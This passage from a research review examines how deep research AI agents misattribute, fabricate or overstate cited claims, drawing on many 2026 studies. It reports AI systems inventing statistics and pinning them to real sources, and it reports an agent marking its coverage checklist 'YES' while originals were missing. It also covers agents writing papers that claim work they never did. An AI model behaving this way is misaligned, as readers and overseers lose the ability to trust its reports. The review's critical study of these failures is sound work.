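MS-Agent lost support in a more avoidable way. Its agents cite notes by internal codes such as 02e74b, which the orchestrator has to replace with the sources' addresses. Sometimes it left the codes in the finished report, where they mean nothing to a reader, and Hirsch and colleagues disregarded them. Some of the sentences with leftover codes may have had good evidence in the notes. Any system that writes from stored notes could have this problem, and a short program that replaces each code with the source's address would fix it.

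TrajectoryKit's problem was more serious. All its traced errors began with the orchestrator, and 95% of them were hallucinations. The orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that doesn't contain it. The reports were still competitive with MS-Agent's on RACE, the benchmark's quality score.

Hirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the models. They suggest that strong orchestrators mostly mishandle citations, while weak ones make things up. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't test it by running the same system with different models.

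### Two changes to AI-Q

They then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English tasks in the benchmark. In one version, the orchestrator received extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, its instructions had an extra sentence: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. The unchanged system's recall differs from the earlier 58.7% because this set of tasks is larger.

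| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation accuracy | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues call the gains in recall substantial, but they could easily be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 5.7 points for the 5.2-point gain with extracts, and about 5.0 points for the 5.1-point gain with the extra instruction. Researchers usually look for a gain of at least two standard errors. The rise in accuracy with extracts comes closest, at 6.5 points with a standard error of 3.6. All three versions worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report one.

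The experiment with extracts is still relevant to stores of notes, because all it did was delete the notes. In the unchanged system, the orchestrator already received the extracts, attached to the end of each note. Report quality hardly changed, so the notes seem to have added little that the orchestrator couldn't get from the extracts, and they may have done some harm. Storing an extract beside a note may not be enough if the writer can still take its claims from the note. But these notes came from a small model that made errors in most of its sentences, and a store of careful single-document notes might do better.

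The extra instruction applies the citation rule to the writer instead of the notes. As intended, it reduced the share of the orchestrator's errors involving a sentence with no citation from 48% to 13%. Some of the gain in recall may come from claims the writer left out, but the paper doesn't give the number of claims in each version. The unchanged RACE score suggests the reports didn't lose much.

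After this change, the researchers' share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Combined with the recall figures, this means their failures rose from about 5 to about 7 per 100 sentences that needed a source. The estimate is rough because the 14.8% comes from the smaller set of tasks, but a rise is what one would expect if the orchestrator's missing citations had been hiding bad notes.

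### Early errors and unused evidence

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked at when errors occur during a run. They reconstructed the visible steps of six deep research systems and checked the claims in both the intermediate summaries and the final report against the documents each system had retrieved. They called a claim a misattribution if the cited documents didn't support it but another retrieved document did, and a fabrication if no retrieved document supported it.

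Fabrication ranged from 9.8% of claims (Perplexity) to 15.1% (Grok), and misattribution from 7.5% (OpenAI) to 21.4% (Salesforce). For Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, the two rates added up to between 22% and 23%, but the mix varied, with OpenAI's system fabricating more and misattributing less than Perplexity's.

These rates shouldn't be taken as typical. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 test questions because two other research agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and designed the other 25 to be unanswerable. Two annotators also reviewed the checker's work on 20 runs and found discrepancies in 71% of the items. After three rounds of review and revision, the figure was about 4%, but the researchers appear to have used the same 20 runs each time, which would make the final version look more accurate than it is.

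With Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones came in the first third of the run, which is a reason to check notes as soon as an agent writes them. But the evidence that early errors cause later ones is weaker than this figure suggests. Zhan and colleagues linked two false claims if the earlier one entailed the later one, so a repeated claim would count. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of the systems' planned actions were built on earlier hallucinations, so an early error seems more likely to be repeated in the text than to misdirect the search.

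Zhan and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system, on 20 questions, and the timing of the errors hardly changed. The share of propagated errors that came late in the run went from 43.4% to 42.7%. They conclude that the errors come more from the workflow than from the model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hirsch and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. A stronger model could make far fewer errors, or errors of another kind, and still make them at the same points in the run.

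The systems also left much of their evidence unused, especially what they found late. In 24 tasks with seven models, *DRBench Pro* (2026) found that 47.0% of the points fully covered by the retrieved material were no longer fully covered in the report. Some of this loss is expected, because writers normally select what to include. But if a writer leaves out a caveat, neither citation accuracy nor citation recall will show the omission.

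### Fixing the claim before writing the prose

Keeping the evidence attached to the claim is one way to limit these losses. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through a chain of five small models, each asked to write a concise summary for the next. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When the models passed on only text, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning after five steps if the same model was used at every step, compared with 31.3% if five different models were used.

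When the same model was used throughout and each claim was passed on with its source, its evidence and a label giving its support status, about 97% of claims kept their meaning. The labels and sources were mostly preserved too. The format may partly explain these results, because the models had to return a form with a field for the claim, which encourages copying.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and takes the choice of claims away from the writer. Its method, claim-locked reporting, is meant for reports on statistical results. Before the model writes any prose, software turns the results into a ledger of claims. Each entry fixes the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state the claim. Checks can lower the permitted strength but never raise it. A program then writes the numbers and tables from the ledger, and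 the language model supplies only the connecting sentences.

Their example comes from a study of brain connections in 248 obese and 180 normal-weight people. The groups differed in 10,041 connections, but in only 8 after adjustment for body mass index, the measure used to define the groups. A report could give the first number correctly and still mislead by presenting it as a separate effect of obesity. The ledger records both numbers in one claim, which must be worded cautiously and without the phrase "independent obesity effect".

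Fan and colleagues generated each report several times and measured how much the numbers overlapped between versions. For the brain studies, the overlap was 98.5% with claim-locked reporting, 61.1% with a template in which a program wrote the numbers but the model chose which findings to include, and 15% to 32% with five methods that left the writing to the model. Most of the stability came from the ledger and the program that wrote out the numbers. The checks on strength added little stability, but they reduced overconfident sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

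A reviewer found no clinical trial summaries in which claim-locked reporting reversed the direction of an effect. This was close to guaranteed, because the program copied the direction that human annotators had already recorded. The other methods started from the same record but still reversed the direction in 5.6% to 14.3% of the summaries that stated one clearly.

The method controls only how a report presents its results. If the ledger is wrong, every version of the report will contain the same mistake, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs results in a structured form, which most web pages don't provide. In a deep research system, a language model would have to fill in the ledger, and could make the same errors there as in a note.

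An entry for the invented dairy farm survey in the previous section might record the source file, the 9% difference and the 412 farms. It could list "farms with robots reported more milk" as an allowed claim and "robots increase yields" as a forbidden one. A model that misread the survey would get the entry wrong, but someone could check the entry against one page before any report used it. AI-Q and MS-Agent did much better with single documents, so it would make sense to fill in each entry from one source and treat any comparison between sources as a new claim that needs its own check.

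## How often citations in finished reports support their claims

Readers of a finished report rarely see the notes behind it, but they can open the pages it links to. Researchers have checked thousands of these links, and the share found to support the report's claims ranges from under 20% to over 90% across studies. Much of that spread arises because the studies count different things.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

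In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC tested 14 language models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They ran every model in a research agent with web search, and their instructions set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The scores therefore describe the models in a common set-up, not products such as ChatGPT's deep research mode.

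A program split each report into sentences and matched them with their citations. Each pair of claim and citation then went through three tests:

- *Link works.* The program can open the page and get its content.
- *Relevant content.* An LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- *Fact check.* An LLM judge decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. The share that passes is a form of citation accuracy.

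| Model | Questions that got a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
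| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

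The eleven closed models nearly always linked to a working page, and usually to one on the right topic. For most of the models, however, the page supported the claim only about half the time. A reader who checks only that the page is on the right topic therefore learns very little about whether the claim is supported.

The differences between models are less certain. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and 130 questions can't produce 83.3% or 16.7%, so each model probably answered only 30 questions. In that case, Pixtral Large's 51.4% comes from five reports. The ranking also doesn't match the models' general strength. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below its predecessor, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 21. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy when they cite more. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, with 1,272 cited passages and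 the lowest score of the closed models. But models also place their citations differently, which can affect their scores.

### How the scoring rules could move these figures

In this test, when a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program attaches it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own.

Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence. The backward rule pairs the citation with all four sentences, and only one pair passes, so accuracy is 25%. A rule that checked only the sentence with the citation would give 100%. Now suppose the page supports the second and third sentences, and the last sentence is the writer's own conclusion. The backward rule gives 50%, and the same-sentence rule gives 0%. The backward rule can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on how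 a model structures its paragraphs. It probably lowers it more often, because paragraphs tend to contain introductory remarks and inferences that no cited page states.

In DEER, Han and colleagues apply a citation to later sentences but not earlier ones, so a citation at the end of the paragraph would not cover the first three sentences.

How much such a rule matters varies from model to model. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models back medical claims with exact quotations, counted how many claims had a citation under narrower and wider rules for which sentences a citation covers. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share was 47.7% under the narrowest rule and 86.3% when a citation could cover up to five neighbouring sentences. With GPT-5.4, it rose only from 99.8% to 100%, because that model placed a citation directly beside nearly every claim. These figures don't measure whether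 the citations supported the claims, but they suggest that a model under strict instructions to cite each claim would lose little from the backward rule. Onweller and colleagues don't report how often their models left citations until the end of a paragraph.

For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words, which is usually enough to identify the topic. Onweller and colleagues also don't state whether the fact check used the same limit. If it did, a correct figure from the twelfth page of an annual report would fail the check, and part of the gap between relevance and support would come from the test itself.

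The judge's instructions are also ambiguous. A claim passes if the page makes it "supported or consistent", and fails if its facts are "contradicted, absent, or uncertain". But a claim that the page never mentions is both consistent with the page and absent from it, so lenient and strict judges could disagree about many pairs. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people.

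These scores are low compared with similar measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.8% here and about 76% as part of FS-Researcher, where a different system wrote the reports and a different program matched claims to sources. The finding that relevance far exceeds support is plausible, but the size of the gap could easily change under other scoring rules.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

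Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by setting seven different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
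| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They suggest that the models still find good pages but mix up the facts as the pages accumulate.

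The paper doesn't state how many questions or pairs each percentage is based on, and the samples may have been very small. GPT-5.4's scores are consistent with as few as 14 pairs at two calls and 120 at 150 calls, and Claude's with as few as 5 and 19. If those are the real numbers, Claude's decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline would be too large to be chance if the pairs were independent, but pairs from the same report aren't. In the main test, GPT-5.4 produced about 72 pairs per report, so the 16.7% could come from two bad reports.

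GPT-5.4's decline is also oddly uneven. Most of it happened as the cap rose from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 lowered the score by less than nine points. In the main test, where the closed models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any cap of 10 or more. Something other than the amount of searching must therefore have differed between the two tests.

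Even if the decline is real, overload is only one possible cause. The researchers set the cap, so a real difference between the levels would be an effect of the cap. But a higher cap changes several things at once, and the score could fall even if the model handled each fact as carefully as before. A model that can make only two calls has a handful of pages to cite and will probably stick to their main points. With 150 calls, it can write a longer report, make more obscure claims, cite longer documents and add more of its own analysis. Under the backward rule, each analytical sentence before a closing citation is another likely failure. Longer documents would also lower the score if the judge saw only the start of each page.

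Knowing how many claims the reports made at each level would help. If the smallest possible counts are right, GPT-5.4 had 11 supported pairs and three unsupported ones at two calls, compared with 58 supported and 77 unsupported at 30 calls. The longer report would then have contained about five times as many supported pairs, despite its many more unsupported ones. A fairer test of overload would keep the claims fixed and vary only the number of other pages in the model's context.

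### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Newer models have replaced all of those that Onweller and colleagues tested. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (October 2026) studied several of the replacements, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. They looked only at each report's main conclusions, which usually draw on several sources. They call it smoothing when a conclusion has some support in every source it cites but is stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies.

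To detect smoothing, one LLM agent searches all the documents cited in the report for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another searches them for limits and contradictions. A judge then compares the conclusion with everything both agents found and scores the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

Across four sets of questions, Sol overstated 25% to 27% of its conclusions, Luna 23% to 32%, Opus 5.5 45% to 54%, Sonnet 5 46% to 60%, and Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93%. These figures are strict because one of the agents has the job of finding objections. A human annotator who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of overstatement, so the large gap between Gemini and the rest is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

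The study also found that systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but among reports from the same system the correlation was close to zero (0.03). This is some evidence against overload, the idea that the number of sources itself causes the errors, though an overstated conclusion isn't quite the same fault as an unsupported fact.

A more likely problem is that the models read little of each source. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets, typically 585 characters long. Chaganti found that, within a range that includes this length, a small model's citations improved markedly when it saw more of each source.

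Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, switched off web search, and had them write their reports again. In some versions, they also told the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were overstated across 61 questions.

| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
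| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change did much alone, but together they removed more than half of the overstatements. This set-up resembles FS-Researcher's writing stage without the notes, so the result supports giving the writer access to full sources but doesn't show whether cited notes would help further.

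*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that covers newer products, scored nine deep research systems on 40 tasks. On evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1.

An LLM judge rates each report against task-specific criteria and also compares it with rival reports, so a score of 86 partly depends on the rivals and doesn't mean that 86% of the citations held. The judge checks only selected claims against their sources. When it chose which of two reports had better evidence, or called a tie, it agreed with people on 58.75% of 80 pairs, the lowest agreement for any of the five qualities that Wu and colleagues measured. Some of these researchers work at Meituan, whose system came second. Still, Gemini also did much worse than the OpenAI and Anthropic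 systems in the smoothing study, which used an entirely different method.

### Claims with no citation beside them

Citation accuracy covers only cited claims, so it can leave out much of a report. In first drafts by four systems on three sets of questions, Chen and colleagues found that 63% to 83% of cited claims were supported, but only 29% to 65% of all claims were.

The choice of measure can change how far apart two systems appear. On one set of questions, citations supported 63.6% of the cited claims in reports from OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and 71.7% in those from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, a gap of about eight points. As a share of all claims, cited or not, the figures were 28.8% and 56.4%, a gap of about 28 points. Fewer than half of the claims in the OpenAI system's reports had a citation.

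Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced the uncited claims back to what the system had found. Their study, from September 2026, concerns ordinary chat answers, which are much shorter than research reports. It used 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and the researchers also sent 1,000 of the prompts to models from the same companies. For answers that used web search, they split the text into claims and looked for support in four steps:

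1. The citation right after the claim supported 30% to 46% of all claims.
2. Other citations in the same answer supported a substantial further share.
3. Pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited supported another 14% to 53% with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
4. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the researchers could find in the search results or citations.

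A store of cited notes should help most with claims in the third group, where the system had a page that supported the claim but didn't pass it on to the reader. If a note can't exist without its source, the writer at least has the reference when it writes the sentence. Claims in the fourth group are riskier. For ChatGPT, a judge that could search the web rated their factual accuracy at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them.

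The judge of support agreed with human annotators in 93% of cases, but this was tested on only 30 examples. To protect the donors' privacy, Amani and colleagues had each company's own model judge that company's answers. The platforms' results may therefore differ because the judges differed.

### Revision breaks citations

Published tests nearly always score the first version of a report, but users often ask for changes. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues tested revisions by asking each system to reflect on its report and revise it, to add one missing point, or to change the format. The table shows how citation accuracy changed, in percentage points, across the three sets of questions.

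| System | Reflect and revise | Add a missing point | Change the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | −2.4 to −10.3 | −10.3 to −16.9 | −8.8 to −19.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | −55.6 to −67.4 | −8.5 to −26.7 | −30.0 to −35.9 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | −3.3 to −8.5 | −5.2 to −9.1 | −1.4 to −5.1 |
| DR Tulu | −2.6 to −5.7 | −4.0 to −5.8 | +1.0 to −5.7 |

Accuracy fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of system, request and question set. The systems carried out about 90% or more of the requests in nearly every case, but they also damaged parts of the report that the user hadn't mentioned. Even a request for bullet points or a summary lowered the OpenAI system's accuracy by 9 to 20 points.

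Sonar's citation accuracy collapsed because 68% of the reports it revised after being asked to reflect contained no citations. Citation accuracy is undefined for such a report, but the size of the fall suggests that Chen and colleagues counted it as zero. Leaving these reports out would have made the measured decline much smaller without making the reports any more useful to readers.

Two remedies protected the content but not the citations. One turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other had a separate model that was good at following instructions make the edits. On a smaller set of 75 questions, adding a missing point normally lowered the OpenAI system's citation accuracy by 22.2 points. The drop was 26.3 points with the editing plan and 30.4 with the separate editor, even though the editor's versions covered more of the required material than the first drafts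 did.

The four systems used models that are now old, and better ones may edit more carefully. But the result still matters for any system that revises its drafts, as FS-Researcher does when it sends sections back for more work. A citation that was right in the first draft needs to be checked again after every revision.

### Why the figures differ so much

Different definitions of "support" can alone produce most of the range in reported support rates. A hypothetical report has 20 claims, one per sentence, in five paragraphs of four sentences, and each paragraph ends with one citation. Four of the five cited pages support the sentence that carries the citation. The cited pages also support four of the other 15 sentences. Eighteen of the 20 claims are true.

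- If each citation covers only its own sentence, citation accuracy is 4/5, or 80%.
- If all 20 claims need a source in the same sentence, citation recall is 4/20, or 20%.
- If citations reach back through the paragraph, accuracy is 8/20, or 40%.
- If the checker searches the whole web instead of opening the cited pages, 18/20, or 90%, of the claims pass.

The last kind of check explains some of the highest scores. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to verify claims by web search on 150 everyday research tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 out of 1 for factual accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the cited pages supported 47.7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 54.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The tasks and systems differ, but the contrast suggests that many claims with bad citations are still true. The bad citations remain a problem for readers who have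 to show where a claim came from.

Other benchmarks don't report the share of claims that are supported. DEER's score for information integrity combines the truth of the claims with citation support and other measures. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) counts unsupported claims per report, so a long report can score worse than a short one with the same accuracy. If a claim cites five pages and two don't support it, that counts as two errors.

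The studies also differ in their models, tasks and systems, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of the range is due to their different definitions. The figures can't show whether cited notes help, because none of these studies ran the same system with and without a store of cited notes.

| System | Date | Unit counted | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 closed models, Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | Claim-and-citation pairs, with closing citations reaching back | Page supports the facts | 39–77% |
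| GPT-5.4 with up to 150 tool calls, same study | May 2026 | Same | Same | 16.7% |
| FS-Researcher, Zhu and colleagues | 2026 | Claim-and-citation pairs | Citation accuracy | 60–78% |
| AI-Q with extracts, Hirsch and colleagues | 2026 | Cited sentences | Citation accuracy | 94.1% |
| Four systems' first drafts, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | Cited claims | Cited pages support the claim | 63–83% |
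| Same drafts | January 2026 | All claims | Same | 29–65% |
| Chat platforms and their models, Amani and colleagues | September 2026 | All claims | The citation right after the claim supports it | 30–46% |
| GPT-5.4 with search, *DailyReport* | June 2026 | Claims | True according to a web search | 0.84 out of 1 |
| Five deep research systems in DEER, Han and colleagues | 2026 | Claims, including those with inherited citations | Combined integrity score | 5.9–7.0 out of 10 |
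| Three systems, *LiveResearchBench* | November 2025 | Sources that fail to support a claim | Errors per report (lower is better) | 13–68 |
| Seven systems, Singha Roy and colleagues | October 2026 | Main conclusions | Materially overstated (lower is better) | 23–93% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, Wu and colleagues | November 2026 | Whole reports | Evidence score, partly relative to rivals | 86.1 out of 100 |

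## How real sources and figures become attached to the wrong claims

Misattribution means attaching a claim to the wrong source, or a figure to the wrong subject, when both the source and the figure are real. The statistics that TrajectoryKit's orchestrator attached to real pages are a different error, because they were invented. An overgeneralised summary is also different, because it cites the right source but goes further than the source does.

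### Five forms of misattribution

Most of the examples can use the invented 2024 survey of Bavarian dairy farms. It found 9% more milk per cow on farms with milking robots, but no difference on farms with fewer than 40 cows.

- *Right figure, wrong subject, date or unit.* "On farms with fewer than 40 cows, those with robots reported 9% more milk." Moving the result to 2021, or turning 9% into 9 litres, would be the same kind of error. The survey's file exists, covers milking robots and even contains the number 9.
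- *Right claim, wrong source.* "Bavarian farms with robots reported 9% more milk", with a citation to a Dutch trial of milking robots. The trial is real and on the same topic, so a reader has to look for the 9% to notice that it isn't there.
- *Two sources merged into a claim that neither makes.* "Farms with robots get 9% more milk at 12% lower labour cost", where the 12% comes from a study of different farms in Denmark. Both files exist and are relevant, and a checker that ticks off the numbers will find each of them.
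- *Someone else's view given as the source's own.* "The farm ministry expects robots to pay for themselves in five years", when the ministry's page only reports a manufacturer's forecast. The page is on topic and contains the forecast, so even a search for the exact words would succeed.
- *A secondary account cited as the original.* "The institute's survey found 9% more milk", with a reference to the survey, when the system had read only a newspaper article about it. A saved file exists and it is about the survey.

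Checking that a source is on the right topic is especially weak protection in a knowledge base, because the agent collected all the pages to answer one question, and even a wrong file will usually be about the right subject. A claim taken from a newspaper's account of a survey but cited to the survey itself can even pass the "According to P, s" test, since the newspaper may report the survey accurately. The citation still leads readers to think the system consulted the survey, when it had only the newspaper's account.

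Current models make such errors. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on numbers from US company filings. When asked how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number comes from a real filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million". In *FinRetrieval* (2026), another test of agents on financial data, the most common error pattern was confusing reporting periods, such as a company's first fiscal quarter and the first calendar quarter.

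*ScholarEval* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model credited two real laboratory methods, CyCIF and CODEX, to the wrong authors.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) measured how often citations lead to the wrong source. Three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions and gave 4,863 citations, of which only 0.7% pointed to records that don't exist. But an LLM judge found that 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims, and a second judge put the figure at 10.6%. In one answer, a model reported that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the article number it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

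The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the full text, though a full-text check of 149 citations found a similar rate of 16.1%. A few non-experts checked a sample and found fewer failures. Checking whether each source was on the same topic as the claim would have caught the eye study, but not a citation to a different vaccine trial.

There is much less evidence on merged claims, borrowed views and secondary accounts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 19 kinds of error planted in cited claims, including wrong dates, wrong organisations and facts from another topic. None of the 19 is a merger of two sources or a secondary account cited as the original. The benchmark's mismatched citations lead to pages on the wrong topic, and these mismatches are the easiest to catch.

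### When a summary replaces the original

In FS-Researcher's published log of a task on driver-assistance systems, the agent used secondary accounts in place of originals without breaking the citation rule. After the first round, it noted that it still lacked two United Nations regulations, one on steering and one on automated lane keeping, and official material from the US road safety agency. In the second round, it tried to download these documents and failed. In the third, it added summaries of the two regulations from other organisations, InterRegs and ATIC.

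The agent then marked every task complete and answered "YES" to the checklist item on exhaustive coverage. It acknowledged that it couldn't access the remaining original documents, but considered the material "cross-validated via reputable summaries" and official US definitions. The log lists only one summary for each regulation, and the agent couldn't check either summary against the original text. The "YES" was generous, because the same checklist item also covers whether any important aspect rests on only one or two weak sources.

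Zhu and colleagues don't print the report from this run, so it may have described the summaries accurately, but the checklists didn't require this. A note that cites the saved InterRegs page satisfies the traceability item, even if its text reads "UN Regulation 157 requires" and doesn't mention InterRegs.

It is often reasonable to use a summary for background, such as what a regulation covers or roughly when it took effect. This is usually better than leaving a gap or letting the model write from memory. A summary isn't enough when the claim depends on exact wording, a numerical limit or an exception. It may also predate an amendment and could therefore give a speed limit that no longer applies.

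In either case, the citation should name the document the system read, with its publisher and date, and state that the system did not consult the original. "UN Regulation 157, as summarised by InterRegs; original not retrieved" would be enough. The best place for this information is the note, because the writer is supposed to take its facts from the notes, and a warning that exists only in the log may never reach the report. The coverage check should also allow "partly" as an answer, with a list of the missing documents.

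### Real numbers in AI-written papers

The most detailed study of misattributed numbers, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examines papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. The researchers gave each of nine agents 15 scientific papers, each with a follow-up project that one of the paper's authors had proposed. For each project, the agent ran the computations and submitted a paper with its code and logs. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity, most often because the paper reported work the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

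In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined the causes of these failures. They first re-analysed all 540 released judgments, four for each submission. Submissions most often failed the criteria that compared the paper with the work behind it. They failed on agreement between paper and code in 52% of cases, and on the traceability of numbers in 38%. They failed criteria aimed at outright cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code, in about 1%. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

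Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 real claims, they traced 158 to the right result, matched 47 to a number in the agent's files that belonged to something else, and found no source for 6. Those 47 made up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, which fell to 81% when the team adjusted for how they had drawn the sample. Two annotators labelled 48 claims separately and agreed on 94% of them, though both belonged to the research team.

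Some of the errors are easy to recognise. One paper gave 0.045 as the average error of its new method, but the number was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its own method. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several runs.

However, the four-in-five figure is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took 1,351 numbers from the papers and added seven to the last digit of each, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590. About 88% of these altered numbers still matched something in the agents' files. At that rate, if the agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched something by chance. In fact, 50 did, including at least three that the annotators labelled as having no source.

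The annotators checked what each matching number described, and the 0.9992 match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But they also counted a claimed multiplier of 1.57 as misattributed when its match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The paper doesn't give the number of errors of each kind, so the share of numbers that agents copied from the wrong place could be well below four in five.

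Searching for the number alone is nearly useless here. It accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the development sample and 87% in a separate test sample.

### Checking the context as well as the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a matching number describes the right thing. It uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same number.
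2. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, such as its label and file name:

   score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both sets together × words around the number)

If nine words surround the number, four are attached to the entry, and three appear in both, the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 9), or 0.32.
3. It repeats the search with ten decoys, slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be an accident.

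The checker certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy. In one paper, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because the number matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high. In another, it did not certify a result of 0.1000 because the best of the 24 matching entries was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11.

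The checker certified 85 claims, of which annotators had judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. In the sample kept for testing, 27 of the 29 certified claims were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of all real claims. Most of the claims it did not certify were also traceable, including 19 of 31 in the test sample. When the checker does not certify a claim, someone should therefore look at it rather than assume it is false.

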